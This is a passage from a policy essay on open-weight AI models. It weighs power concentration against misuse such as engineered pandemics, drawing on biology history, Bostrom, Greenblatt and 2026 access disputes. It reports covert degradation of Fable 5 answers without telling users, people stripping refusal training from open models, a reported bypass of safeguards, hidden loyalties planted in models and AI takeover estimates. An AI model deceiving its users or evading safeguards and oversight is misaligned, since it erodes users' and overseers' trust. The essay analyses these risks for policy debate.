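Biologists made much the same case before modern AI existed. In their *DARPA Open-Source Biology Letter* of October 2000, Rob Carlson and Roger Brent of the Molecular Sciences Institute in Berkeley asked DARPA, the US military's research agency, to fund what they called open-source biology. They wanted to build a free collection of standard genetic parts, with the know-how to use them, that anyone could extend as programmers extend a shared operating system. At the time, four corporations controlled most of the materials and patents needed to engineer plants. DuPont owned the most widely used system for rearranging DNA at chosen sites, and other companies spent millions of dollars working around its patents.

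Carlson and Brent thought a society with many competent biologists would be safer as well as richer, because more people would find and fix faults. They did not want most American wheat in 2009 to depend on a genetic system as unreliable as Windows 95. If somebody sabotaged an engineered organism, people in many places would know how to work around the damage. More citizens would also understand biology well enough to take part in political decisions about it.

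In "Open Source Biology and Its Impact on Industry" (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2001), Carlson predicted that these skills would spread whatever companies did. He observed that all organisms share a basic set of biochemical parts and usually gain an advantage by using them in new ways. He expected companies likewise to compete on design, with none able to keep a monopoly on the parts. He also thought equipment would become cheaper. A chip factory cost more than $1 billion, while biological manufacturing needed little more than a brewery's vats and pumps. He called the dangers "real and considerable", but argued that no country could control the technology by restricting research within its borders, and that more research and education would protect people better.

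Drew Endy is a Stanford bioengineer who helped found an international student competition in genetic engineering. In *A View from the CT Foxhole*, a CTC Sentinel interview during the COVID-19 pandemic, he said that people experimenting in garages build an economy's technical skills, which lead to better tools, then discoveries and finally better defences. He also suggested that a country whose public health system could visibly defeat a disease would be a less tempting target.

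Carlson and Endy now seem to disagree about how much control is compatible with this. Carlson (2024), in *Written comments for Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology*, argued that restricting access to DNA synthesis encourages piracy and makes everyone less secure. He said that no data showed such regulation improving security, and put the burden of proof on regulators. That proof is hard to produce when a disaster is rare or has never happened, even if the regulation works. Endy, by contrast, evidently wants biological skills to spread widely but still wants DNA orders checked. He warned of the dangers of widely distributed biological manufacturing in a report that The Washington Times (2025) covered, and his name appears among the signatories of *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, a June 2026 letter asking governments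 to make suppliers screen orders for DNA.

Richard Jefferson, the molecular biologist who founded the non-profit CAMBIA, cared more about who gets to innovate than about security. He learned that giving a tool away may not keep a field open. In 1987 he began sending scientists free kits for GUS, a test that turns plant cells blue where an inserted gene is active. In *Science as Social Enterprise*, Jefferson recounts how researchers working for Monsanto used GUS to put genes into soybeans for the first time. That work led to Monsanto's herbicide-resistant soybeans, which Jefferson calls the biggest money-maker in plant biotechnology.

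Publicly funded teams discovered that a soil bacterium called *Agrobacterium* can insert genes into plants. Over the next 20 years, inventors filed more than a thousand patents on ways of using it, and large companies, notably Monsanto, ended up with the most important rights. Although taxpayers had paid for the discovery, a small firm could hardly find out whose permission it needed to use the bacterium.

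Jefferson compares a biological technology to a wheel that needs all its spokes. A scientist who puts one spoke in the public domain cannot make others share theirs. Jefferson's solution was the BiOS licence, which is free, but users must share any improvements they patent with other licensees, must not use patents to block those licensees, and must publish what they learn about the technology's biological safety. Many licences for open-weight AI models have no such conditions, so a company can fine-tune a free model and keep the result closed.

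More than fifty organisations, including large multinationals, took up BiOS licences within about two years. But very few of the almost one thousand registered users of CAMBIA's website for joint research contributed much. Jefferson blamed slow, expensive experiments and a career system that rewards scientists for being first rather than for sharing.

### Does access bring power?

The weakest premise in the argument is that a copy of a tool is enough to let people compete with its richest users. Monsanto got the GUS test on the same terms as a poor university laboratory, but it also had the money, patents and seed business to profit from it.

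This argument may be harder to make for AI than for biology. Carlson could plausibly hope that biology equipment would shrink to the size of a brewery or a garage. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that AI is instead moving into ever larger data centres, because developers make it more intelligent by using more computing power and data. Even in biology, where amateurs set up community laboratories, access has not clearly shifted power. In *Distributed Biotechnology*, Delfanti (2017) studied these groups and the companies that supply their equipment and online platforms. Delfanti argues that institutions diluted the movement's power to disrupt the industry as they absorbed its tools and practices.

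Advocates can reply that most people do not have to use an open tool to be protected by it, because it may be enough that customers could credibly switch. In an invented example, a hospital pays $100,000 a year for a closed model. An equally good open-weight model would cost $90,000 a year to run, plus $60,000 once to move the hospital's records and software. Over three years that averages $110,000 a year, so the closed model's owner can raise its price almost that far before the hospital gains by leaving. If the hospital has prepared so that moving would cost only $6,000, the limit falls to $92,000, and the hospital benefits without leaving because the owner has to cut its price to keep it as a customer. The same pressure applies to other terms, such as how closely the owner monitors its customers' activity.

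This is the best argument for open weights as a limit on companies. Ordinary people can rent computers from competing suppliers, so they don't need to own data centres, but the argument depends on how easily they can switch. Krikorian thinks the difficulty of switching increasingly comes from the software around a model, which controls what an application can see, remember and do. He compares its users to farmers who bought tractors outright but found that the manufacturer had kept control of the software. He advises developers to store their records in formats they can take elsewhere and to keep a second model ready. By Mozilla's count, open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue. Krikorian attributes the gap to lock-in, though low prices for open models could also explain part of it.

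The threat to leave also weakens if the alternatives fall behind, which would happen if companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral stopped releasing new open-weight models. A research commons like the one Konwinski proposes could then help.

Even a perfect right to leave protects people only as customers. Workers cannot switch away from an AI system that their employer has chosen, and citizens cannot opt out of the systems an army uses. A president with obedient military robots would not depend on customers. Openness would have to restrain such a president through outside checks, with independent experts searching the robots' models for hidden loyalties, but armies are unlikely to publish those models' weights.

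## The case that open release puts dangerous tools in too many hands

Open weights give someone who wants to start an epidemic the same freedom they give a hospital, and opponents of open release worry about models that could seriously help such a person. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot recall them or monitor their use, and users can undo any training to refuse dangerous requests. So anyone who wants the model's dangerous abilities can have them permanently. If a single user could cause a catastrophe, it makes little difference that almost all the others are harmless.

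*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that people can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it for harmless purposes, and that standard tests often miss the change. Licences do little to make up for weakened safeguards. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

The last part of the argument depends on numbers. Suppose a million people have a model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it to start a deadly epidemic. These figures are invented. The chance that at least one of them succeeds in a given year is

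1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

If the same people had to use a closed service that stopped 99 of every 100 attempts that would otherwise succeed, the chance would fall to about 1%. Most misuse, such as fraud, harms a limited number of people, so the benefits of an open model to honest users may outweigh the losses. But an epidemic spreads far beyond the person who starts it, and the benefits would have to be enormous to make up for one.

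### Why irreversibility favours waiting

Being unable to withdraw a model matters most when nobody knows how dangerous it is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and that the developer will find out within a year. Public use during that year is worth 5 units. A dangerous model would do 20 units of harm if the developer could withdraw it after a year, and 100 units if not. If the developer can withdraw the model, the expected harm is 2 units, less than the benefit of 5, so the developer should publish now. If the developer can't, the expected harm is 10 units, and the developer should wait.

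Waiting to release a model helps only if the developer learns something in the meantime and nobody else publishes a similar one. The harm from a released model may also shrink over time, since its abilities change little while defences improve. Keeping a model closed can have irreversible results too. If its owner used exclusive access to seize power, as Forethought fears, people might never get another chance to open it.

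### Anthropic's position

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out the company's position in a post on 27 July 2026, three days after the open-weights letter. Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

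He worries less about open weights than about an authoritarian government, most likely China's, building more powerful AI than the United States has and using it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks this danger exists whether or not anyone publishes the weights, because the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

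His secondary concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models' own aims will be seriously flawed. He thinks open-weight models may add to this risk because developers can't easily restrict, monitor or withdraw them. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

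Amodei proposes that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and act against industrial-scale distillation. He would also require safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, while exempting less capable ones from start-ups and universities. Testing would need to be worldwide to work, and he thinks China might cooperate because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. He accepts the letter's claims that open weights give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses, but he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology.

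Amodei's main fear is therefore also a fear of domination. But his remedy would protect the lead of American companies, where Forethought thinks a coup could begin. Open release may also aid repression more than he allows, because a government that can't train a leading model can still download a good one. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, a February 2026 post, claims that China, Russia and other authoritarian governments already use open models for surveillance.

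Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it stands to gain a great deal if customers distrust open ones. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, and it went public that November, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* noted that critics accuse the company of talking down open models to hold off cheaper competitors.

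Amodei answers that although a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, this has never been his goal. He opposes a ban even though Anthropic would profit from it, which is some evidence that he means it. But the measures he supports could also help the company. Action against distillation would make it harder for cheaper rivals to learn from Anthropic's models, and mandatory testing, which would also apply to Anthropic's own models, might keep the most capable open models off the market.

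Amodei also wrote that testing should establish whether open models are riskier. In October 2026, Guillaume Princen, who leads Anthropic's sales outside the United States, was less careful and said that open models carry more risk "by definition", as quoted by Bergen and Mackenzie in *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks*.

OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that nobody can recall a released model. Volný's *Otevřené modely AI nikdo nevypne, varuje Anthropic* (2026), a Czech news report, pointed out that OpenAI concedes this in the documentation for its own open-weight models. OpenAI had no commercial reason to exaggerate the dangers of a product it was releasing.

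### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The argument against open release is a special case of a broader argument about technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

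Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless it leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, roughly today's, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when the stakes are high. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation, Bostrom means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

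Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the materials, and somebody would eventually have destroyed a city. In reality, making a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He thinks this was luck, since nobody knew a bomb would be so hard to make until physicists had worked it out.

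A weapon can threaten civilisation without being very easy to make if it is destructive enough. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to make one small nuclear bomb, and most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a disease that killed billions, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because one success would be enough. This is why opponents of open release worry so much about biology.

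Bostrom treats his hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Some evidence supports that view. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare.

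But trained biologists are an unusual group, and their restraint is weak evidence of how angry people who have never had the skills would behave. A small apocalyptic residual would not much reassure Bostrom either. He estimates that halving it might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would take. If one is enough, cutting the number from 1,000 to 500 would barely reduce the risk.

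### A remedy that concentrates power

Bostrom considers several ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Halting all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe, and changing everyone's motives is probably impossible. He concludes that general protection would require extremely effective policing and a global authority able to make states cooperate.

To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings as they arrive. When it flags something suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of its economic output. Every country would have to take part, because an epidemic that began in one could spread to the rest. In principle,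 he says, a single superpower could achieve this if it became dominant enough to impose the system on everyone else in an emergency.

Such a superpower would fit the definition of power concentration almost exactly, since opponents who couldn't meet in private would have great difficulty removing it. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that political progress might end if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government. He does not say that the benefits outweigh these dangers, but he warns against waiting for a clear threat before deciding, since the surveillance system would take years to build and the warning might come only days before the threat. A government could build the system and leave it mostly unused, but a later government might use it for repression.

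Smaller measures could reduce the danger in biology while restricting freedom less. Bostrom suggests background checks in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored suppliers make DNA instead of selling synthesis machines to everyone. Relying on a few suppliers would give them more control over one tool, but courts and governments could still control them. It would also protect against only some threats.

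The February 2026 post on open models applies Bostrom's problem to AI. It recounts an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, who expected the owners of much more powerful closed systems to detect and stop terrorists who used open ones. The post replies that closed models are not far enough ahead to make this possible, and that no single country could realistically police the world. Even if Kokotajlo is right, people's safety would depend on whoever controlled those systems. The post doesn't call for restrictions on open models, which it describes as one of the few checks on the leading AI companies, but it identifies no proposed defence against their worst dangers except something like global surveillance. Amodei would find it hard to accept that defence, because he has warned that some large-scale AI surveillance should perhaps count as a crime against humanity.

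### Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

In May 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that publishing the weights of models that really had this ability would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, though this estimate is very uncertain.

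The estimate compares a world where anyone can download such models with one where nobody can and closed models have good safeguards against helping with biological weapons. If those safeguards were poor, open release would add fewer deaths. The estimate also depends heavily on how many at least slightly competent people would attempt an attack. Greenblatt thinks publicity could raise that number, as it may have with mass shootings. Better screening of DNA orders would reduce the risk.

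In most years the extra deaths might be close to zero. The average is high because of a small chance of a very large event. Greenblatt thinks open release would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 expected deaths a year.

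The rest of the 100,000 must come from a larger increase in the chance, from pandemics deadlier than COVID-19, or from smaller attacks. For instance, a 0.1% chance of 100 million deaths would account for the full 100,000. He does not publish a full calculation, so the total is a judgement.

Righetti (2025) reaches a lower figure with a more detailed model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which considers AI systems that coach people through both laboratory work and planning an attack. He estimated that, without new precautions, these systems would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the higher figure. The median estimates of six specialists and five highly accurate forecasters rose from 2,000 to 8,000.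 If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, Righetti's own estimate would rise to 50,000 deaths a year. He expects more frequent but smaller disasters than Greenblatt does, with a central figure of 2.5 million deaths in an epidemic. He did not study open weights specifically.

Despite his estimate, Greenblatt advised people who worry most about AI escaping human control not to campaign against releasing models at this level. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study and alter capable models, which may help them make AI safer. They also let the public see what AI can do, which Greenblatt thinks could make it harder for people to carry out a coup with AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected death toll from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. In a world of eight billion people, open weights would need to reduce that 20% by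 only 0.00125 percentage points to save 100,000 lives in expectation. He also thought that fighting the many supporters of open models would lose campaigners political goodwill.

He did not campaign for release either, because he thought it would impose "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He said developers who published such models should at least test them properly, leave virology out of the training data and publicly support better screening of DNA orders. He also wanted people to hold companies to their existing safety promises.

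One reader of Greenblatt's post objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and did most of their work on small ones. If that remains true, developers could provide much of the benefit to safety research by publishing only small models, which are also easier to train without biology data. Greenblatt accepts that open weights would matter much less if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

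Greenblatt thinks open weights would probably start to do more harm than good once models could significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He also expects the biological danger to grow sharply once AI can speed up research on new weapons, though he is less sure at what point this would make release harmful overall. Even then, he doubts that campaigning against release would be the best use of effort, since companies and governments would probably not want to release such models. He does not appear to have published a revised estimate since June 2025.

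### How much protection from domination would justify the deaths?

Greenblatt weighed deaths from open release mainly against an AI takeover. The same arithmetic works for domination by people. What follows is an illustration, not a forecast. Ten years at 100,000 expected deaths a year comes to one million. Suppose that lasting domination of the whole world would be as bad as the loss of all eight billion lives. Open release then breaks even if it reduces the probability of domination by

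(100,000 × 10) ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000125,

or 0.0125 percentage points. That is one chance in 8,000. The answer moves in direct proportion to the number of deaths and the number of years, and in inverse proportion to the weight given to domination.

| Change to the inputs | Fall in probability needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0125 percentage points |
| 12,000 extra deaths a year, Righetti's central estimate | 0.0015 points |
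| One million extra deaths a year | 0.125 points |
| Two years of extra deaths instead of ten | 0.0025 points |
| World domination is a tenth as bad | 0.125 points |
| Domination affects one country of 340 million people, and is a tenth as bad as killing them | 2.9 points |

The last row is closest to the coups that Forethought describes. Tom Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, so openness would have to cut it to about 7%. If one million deaths a year are added, the required fall would be 29 points, more than the whole risk he estimated.

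Nobody can measure an effect as small as one chance in 8,000, or even tell whether openness makes domination less likely, so the low break-even figure does not show that the benefit justifies the risk. Openness might make domination more likely, by giving repressive governments better tools or by causing a disaster that leads frightened voters to accept Bostrom's surveillance. Release would then add to both the expected deaths and the risk of domination. Counting domination as equal to eight billion deaths also lets tiny probabilities decide the result, including tiny risks from release. If open release added 0.0125 percentage points to the chance of human extinction, on top of the million expected deaths, openness would have to prevent twice as much domination to break even.

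How to weigh the risk of dictatorship against the risk of death is a moral judgement. Some people would rather live under a dictator than die, while others would accept a high risk of death to keep their descendants free. Greenblatt argued that a company releasing a dangerous model would be acting aggressively and on its own authority unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

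## The case for sharing access without releasing everything

Supporters of a middle position would publish most models and data, restrict only the most dangerous part, and let enough outsiders use and inspect that part so that no owner has sole access to it. They argue that the risk of misuse grows with every extra user, but a fairly small number of independent users may be enough to guard against domination.

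An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose, as before, that each person with a dangerous model has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it to start a deadly epidemic. With a million users, the yearly chance of an epidemic was 63%. If only 100 organisations have the model, and each lets 100 of its staff use it, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

Now suppose the model's owner tries to abuse it, and each organisation has just a 5% chance of noticing and raising the alarm. The chance that at least one does so is

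1 − (1 − 0.05)^100 ≈ 99%.

Giving the model to another million people would barely raise that 99% but would greatly increase the risk of an epidemic. However, the calculation assumes the organisations act independently. If whoever grants access chooses only friends, or can cut everyone off at once, 100 organisations may offer little more protection than one.

### How managed access works

Under managed access to a model, the weights stay on the provider's computers. The provider checks who its customers are, sorts them into tiers with different safeguards, and keeps records so that it can investigate misuse and close accounts. In 2026 Anthropic had two such tiers for its most capable models. It offered Mythos 5 to selected organisations, and on 9 June it put Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities but more safeguards, on general release. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks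 back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the service openly passed requests about certain cybersecurity and biology topics to a weaker model.

Anthropic did not expect Fable's safeguards to be perfect, so it also kept customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) predicts that someone will probably find a method that works broadly against the safeguards. The operator of a closed service can respond to such a discovery by changing the safeguards.

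Human genetics has used tiered access for years. All of Us, a research programme run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), publishes summary figures for anyone to read. Registered researchers can study individual health records with names removed, but they need further approval to study DNA sequences.

Researchers often study such data inside a secure research environment, which lets them analyse records without taking a copy away. They send in their code, which runs on isolated machines with no incoming internet connection. Someone checks that the results don't reveal anything about individual patients before they leave the environment. OpenSAFELY does this with health records in England. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that such systems have been shown to work at scale for health research, but not yet for training large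 AI models.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues want to apply these methods to data about dangerous viruses, an idea they also proposed in *Science* in February 2026. They reason that an AI model's abilities depend on its training data, and early tests suggest that genomic models do worse on tasks involving viruses if developers leave virus data out. But anyone who can get the missing data can fine-tune an open-weight model on it. Producing the data takes expensive laboratory work, while computing power and programming skills are increasingly easy to get, so the data may be the easiest of the three to control.

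Their Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) run from 0 to 4. Each level has stricter controls than the one before.

| Level | Data, in general terms | Who could use it | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants, fungi and similar organisms | People with managed access | Access logs and download limits |
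| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | People with accredited identities | Hardware security keys and hidden marks that trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | People with approval for a specific use | Secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous to humans | People who pass screening in advance | Secure research environment with stronger identity checks |

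Bloomfield and colleagues expect the vast majority of biological data to fall in BDL-0, though they give no percentage. They call their examples for each level preliminary. Some of the controls are unproven. For instance, a hidden mark in a DNA sequence is hard to preserve once someone edits the sequence.

They propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in biology, AI, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules specific enough for scientists to apply without much judgement. The rules would name the virus families and the kinds and amounts of data at each level. The scientist leading a project would classify its data before collecting any. A local or regional committee would then review that classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board or its delegates would review the most worrying types of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an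 independent body.

The deadlines and appeals are meant to address problems with access to human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues note that NIH committees can take months to decide who may use the data, and that scientists have complained of decisions that seem arbitrary or aimed at unpopular lines of research. Appealing is difficult or impossible. NIH also funds much of the research it oversees, so Bloomfield and colleagues want a board separate from the funder. The board's rules would also cover private companies, whereas many existing rules bind only scientists with government grants.

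Support for this particular scheme may be narrower than it sounds. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues say only that the researchers met for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering and endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI.

### Outbreaks, careers and data already online

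During an outbreak, delays in sharing data can lead to more deaths. Vaccine developers could start work on COVID-19 quickly because scientists published the virus's genome early. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and continuing outbreak. But somebody has to recognise the outbreak first, and until then the restrictions could delay access. A new virus's genome alone would normally fall in BDL-1, where users would not need approval for each project, so the delay might be short. Data on what its mutations do could be in BDL-3 or BDL-4, and delays there could hold up vaccines or treatments. Once scientists published data under the exemption, nobody could restrict it again when the outbreak ended.

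Restricting data could also hurt scientists' careers. They earn citations and find collaborators when other people reuse their data, and many funders and journals expect them to share it. A virologist with restricted data might lose out to a colleague who studies a harmless organism. Still, human geneticists have built successful careers on data that others must apply to use. Virologists could do the same if journals accepted restricted datasets and applications took days instead of months. Small laboratories would need help with the cost, and Bloomfield and colleagues ask Congress to fund a shared research environment for them.

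Under the proposal, AI developers also could not take weights out of the secure environment if the model was trained on the most hazardous data, so nobody could publish those weights. But restricting that data would make it safer to release other genomic models openly, because users would find it harder to add the abilities those models lack. Advocates of open models could reasonably accept this tradeoff if the restricted levels continued to cover only a small amount of data.

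Data already on the internet is a bigger problem, because nobody can withdraw every copy. The proposed rules would cover only new data, so they would do the most good if scientists have yet to produce much of the data that matters. Bloomfield and colleagues think measurements of viral mutations' effects are especially important, because it is hard to predict a virus's behaviour from its genome alone. But they acknowledge that several models already use only sequences to predict how well viruses will reproduce. If sequences turn out to be enough, the scheme would need revising, and restrictions on new measurements would protect people much less.

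Other countries would have to adopt similar rules. A virus dataset published in one country is available everywhere, and a scientist who faces restrictions at home may be able to collaborate with someone who doesn't.

### Sharing AI to prevent coups

Forethought reaches a similar compromise from the opposite direction. It is mainly concerned that a small group will have AI that nobody else can match, and making every capability public would do most to prevent that. But it accepts that some capabilities are too dangerous for general release, so it proposes that who gets access should depend on the capability.

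Forethought would usually give the public access to AI that is good at strategic planning and general intellectual work. A leader's opponents should be able to get AI advice on defending a constitution if the leader can get advice on weakening it. When public release would be unsafe, Forethought recommends sharing these capabilities with a developer's staff and board, auditors, the executive and legislative branches of government, representatives of all political parties, and foreign governments.

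Forethought would limit other capabilities more tightly. People who secure critical computer systems would get advanced hacking abilities first, and several parties would monitor how they use them. Staff and auditors would have access to AI that can do AI research, so that no executive could use methods they can't detect to hide a loyalty in a model. AI that designs weapons would not be widely available, and several government bodies would oversee it.

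Forethought warns that locking a dangerous capability away from everyone works only if nobody can get round the lock, since the first person to do so would have exclusive access. Sharing has a similar weakness if one person controls the list of users. A president could cut off opposition legislators just when they needed the capability, unless the law or a contract gave them access that he couldn't revoke. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could dismantle many of its safeguards, but hopes that removing some would require other people's agreement and that the rest would make a coup look less promising in the first place.

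### Publicly owned models

Public bodies could also build models of their own. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with open weights, training code and documented data. But a public model doesn't have to be open. A government could run a more dangerous one as a managed service, under terms of use debated by a legislature rather than written by a company.

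Cost is one obstacle to public models. Another is that a state that pays for a model may also want to control who uses it, so public ownership could replace private control with political control. That danger is greatest if the public model is the only leading model. Forethought points out that nobody outside a single national project might know enough to check its systems for hidden loyalties. Public models would therefore protect people best alongside other leading models, preferably in several countries and under managers whom a head of government can't easily dismiss.

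### Anthropic and Washington as gatekeepers

Every form of managed access gives somebody the power to refuse requests. Three disputes in 2026 showed how companies and governments may use that power.

The first concerned the Anthropic policy that Konwinski criticised, which appeared in the 319-page safety document released with Fable 5. When Anthropic's safeguards detected a request about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, they weakened the answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said it didn't want to speed up the developers most willing to break its terms. Critics objected within hours of the release. By the next day the company had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", as Goldman reported, and said it would make these safeguards visible. The Decoder's *Claude Fable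 5* gives a similar account.

Konwinski says that Anthropic reversed course, but the company only stopped concealing the restriction and kept the restriction in place. Public criticism worked quickly, partly because Anthropic had itself disclosed the policy. Howard complained at the time that Anthropic would increase the imbalance of power by limiting others while still using its top model for its own AI research. Anthropic had a plausible safety reason for the limit, but the limit also protected its lead, and outsiders could not tell how much each mattered.

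Three days after Fable's release, the US government overrode Anthropic's decisions about who could use its models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

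According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government had not given the public enough information to judge who was right.

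In late June officials let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. They lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate with it on future models. The Commerce Department said it could restore the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Some European politicians called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI.

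The June order may also make it harder for companies to restrain a president. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Defense Department had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. There is no clear evidence that the order was a punishment for this refusal. But a company preparing to sell shares to the public has a strong reason to avoid another shutdown, so it may find the next request harder to refuse. Managed access could therefore concentrate power in the government even if the company keeps the weights.

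Other developers soon faced similar pressure. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, disliked the idea of officials choosing customers. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases.

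President Trump signed an order in June creating a voluntary system for officials to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The White House gave companies the details in August but did not plan to publish them. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news report based on American coverage, said the tests covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. American open-weight models were exempt at first, although officials might test them later if they became much more capable. If the aim is to prevent misuse, the exemption is odd, because testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw.

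### What Washington did about Chinese open-weight models

The government had far less control over Chinese open-weight models than over Fable. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce the risks of such models only at certain chokepoints.

US officials spent much of 2026 considering restrictions on the companies that make Chinese AI models and the businesses that use them. A panel from several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. But the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June. By July, officials were considering cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases instead of a ban, according to *The U.S. May Not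 Ban Chinese AI* (2026). They later discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese models, which The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes as a "name and shame" campaign.

None of this had produced a general ban when Zhou (2026) reviewed the debate in mid-October in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, and there was no sign of one by the end of November. In November the Commerce Department did act on chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* explains that suppliers would need permission to sell to data centres that rented large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold was roughly the power of 330 advanced Nvidia chips. This could slow the development of future Chinese models, but it did not stop Americans from using existing ones.

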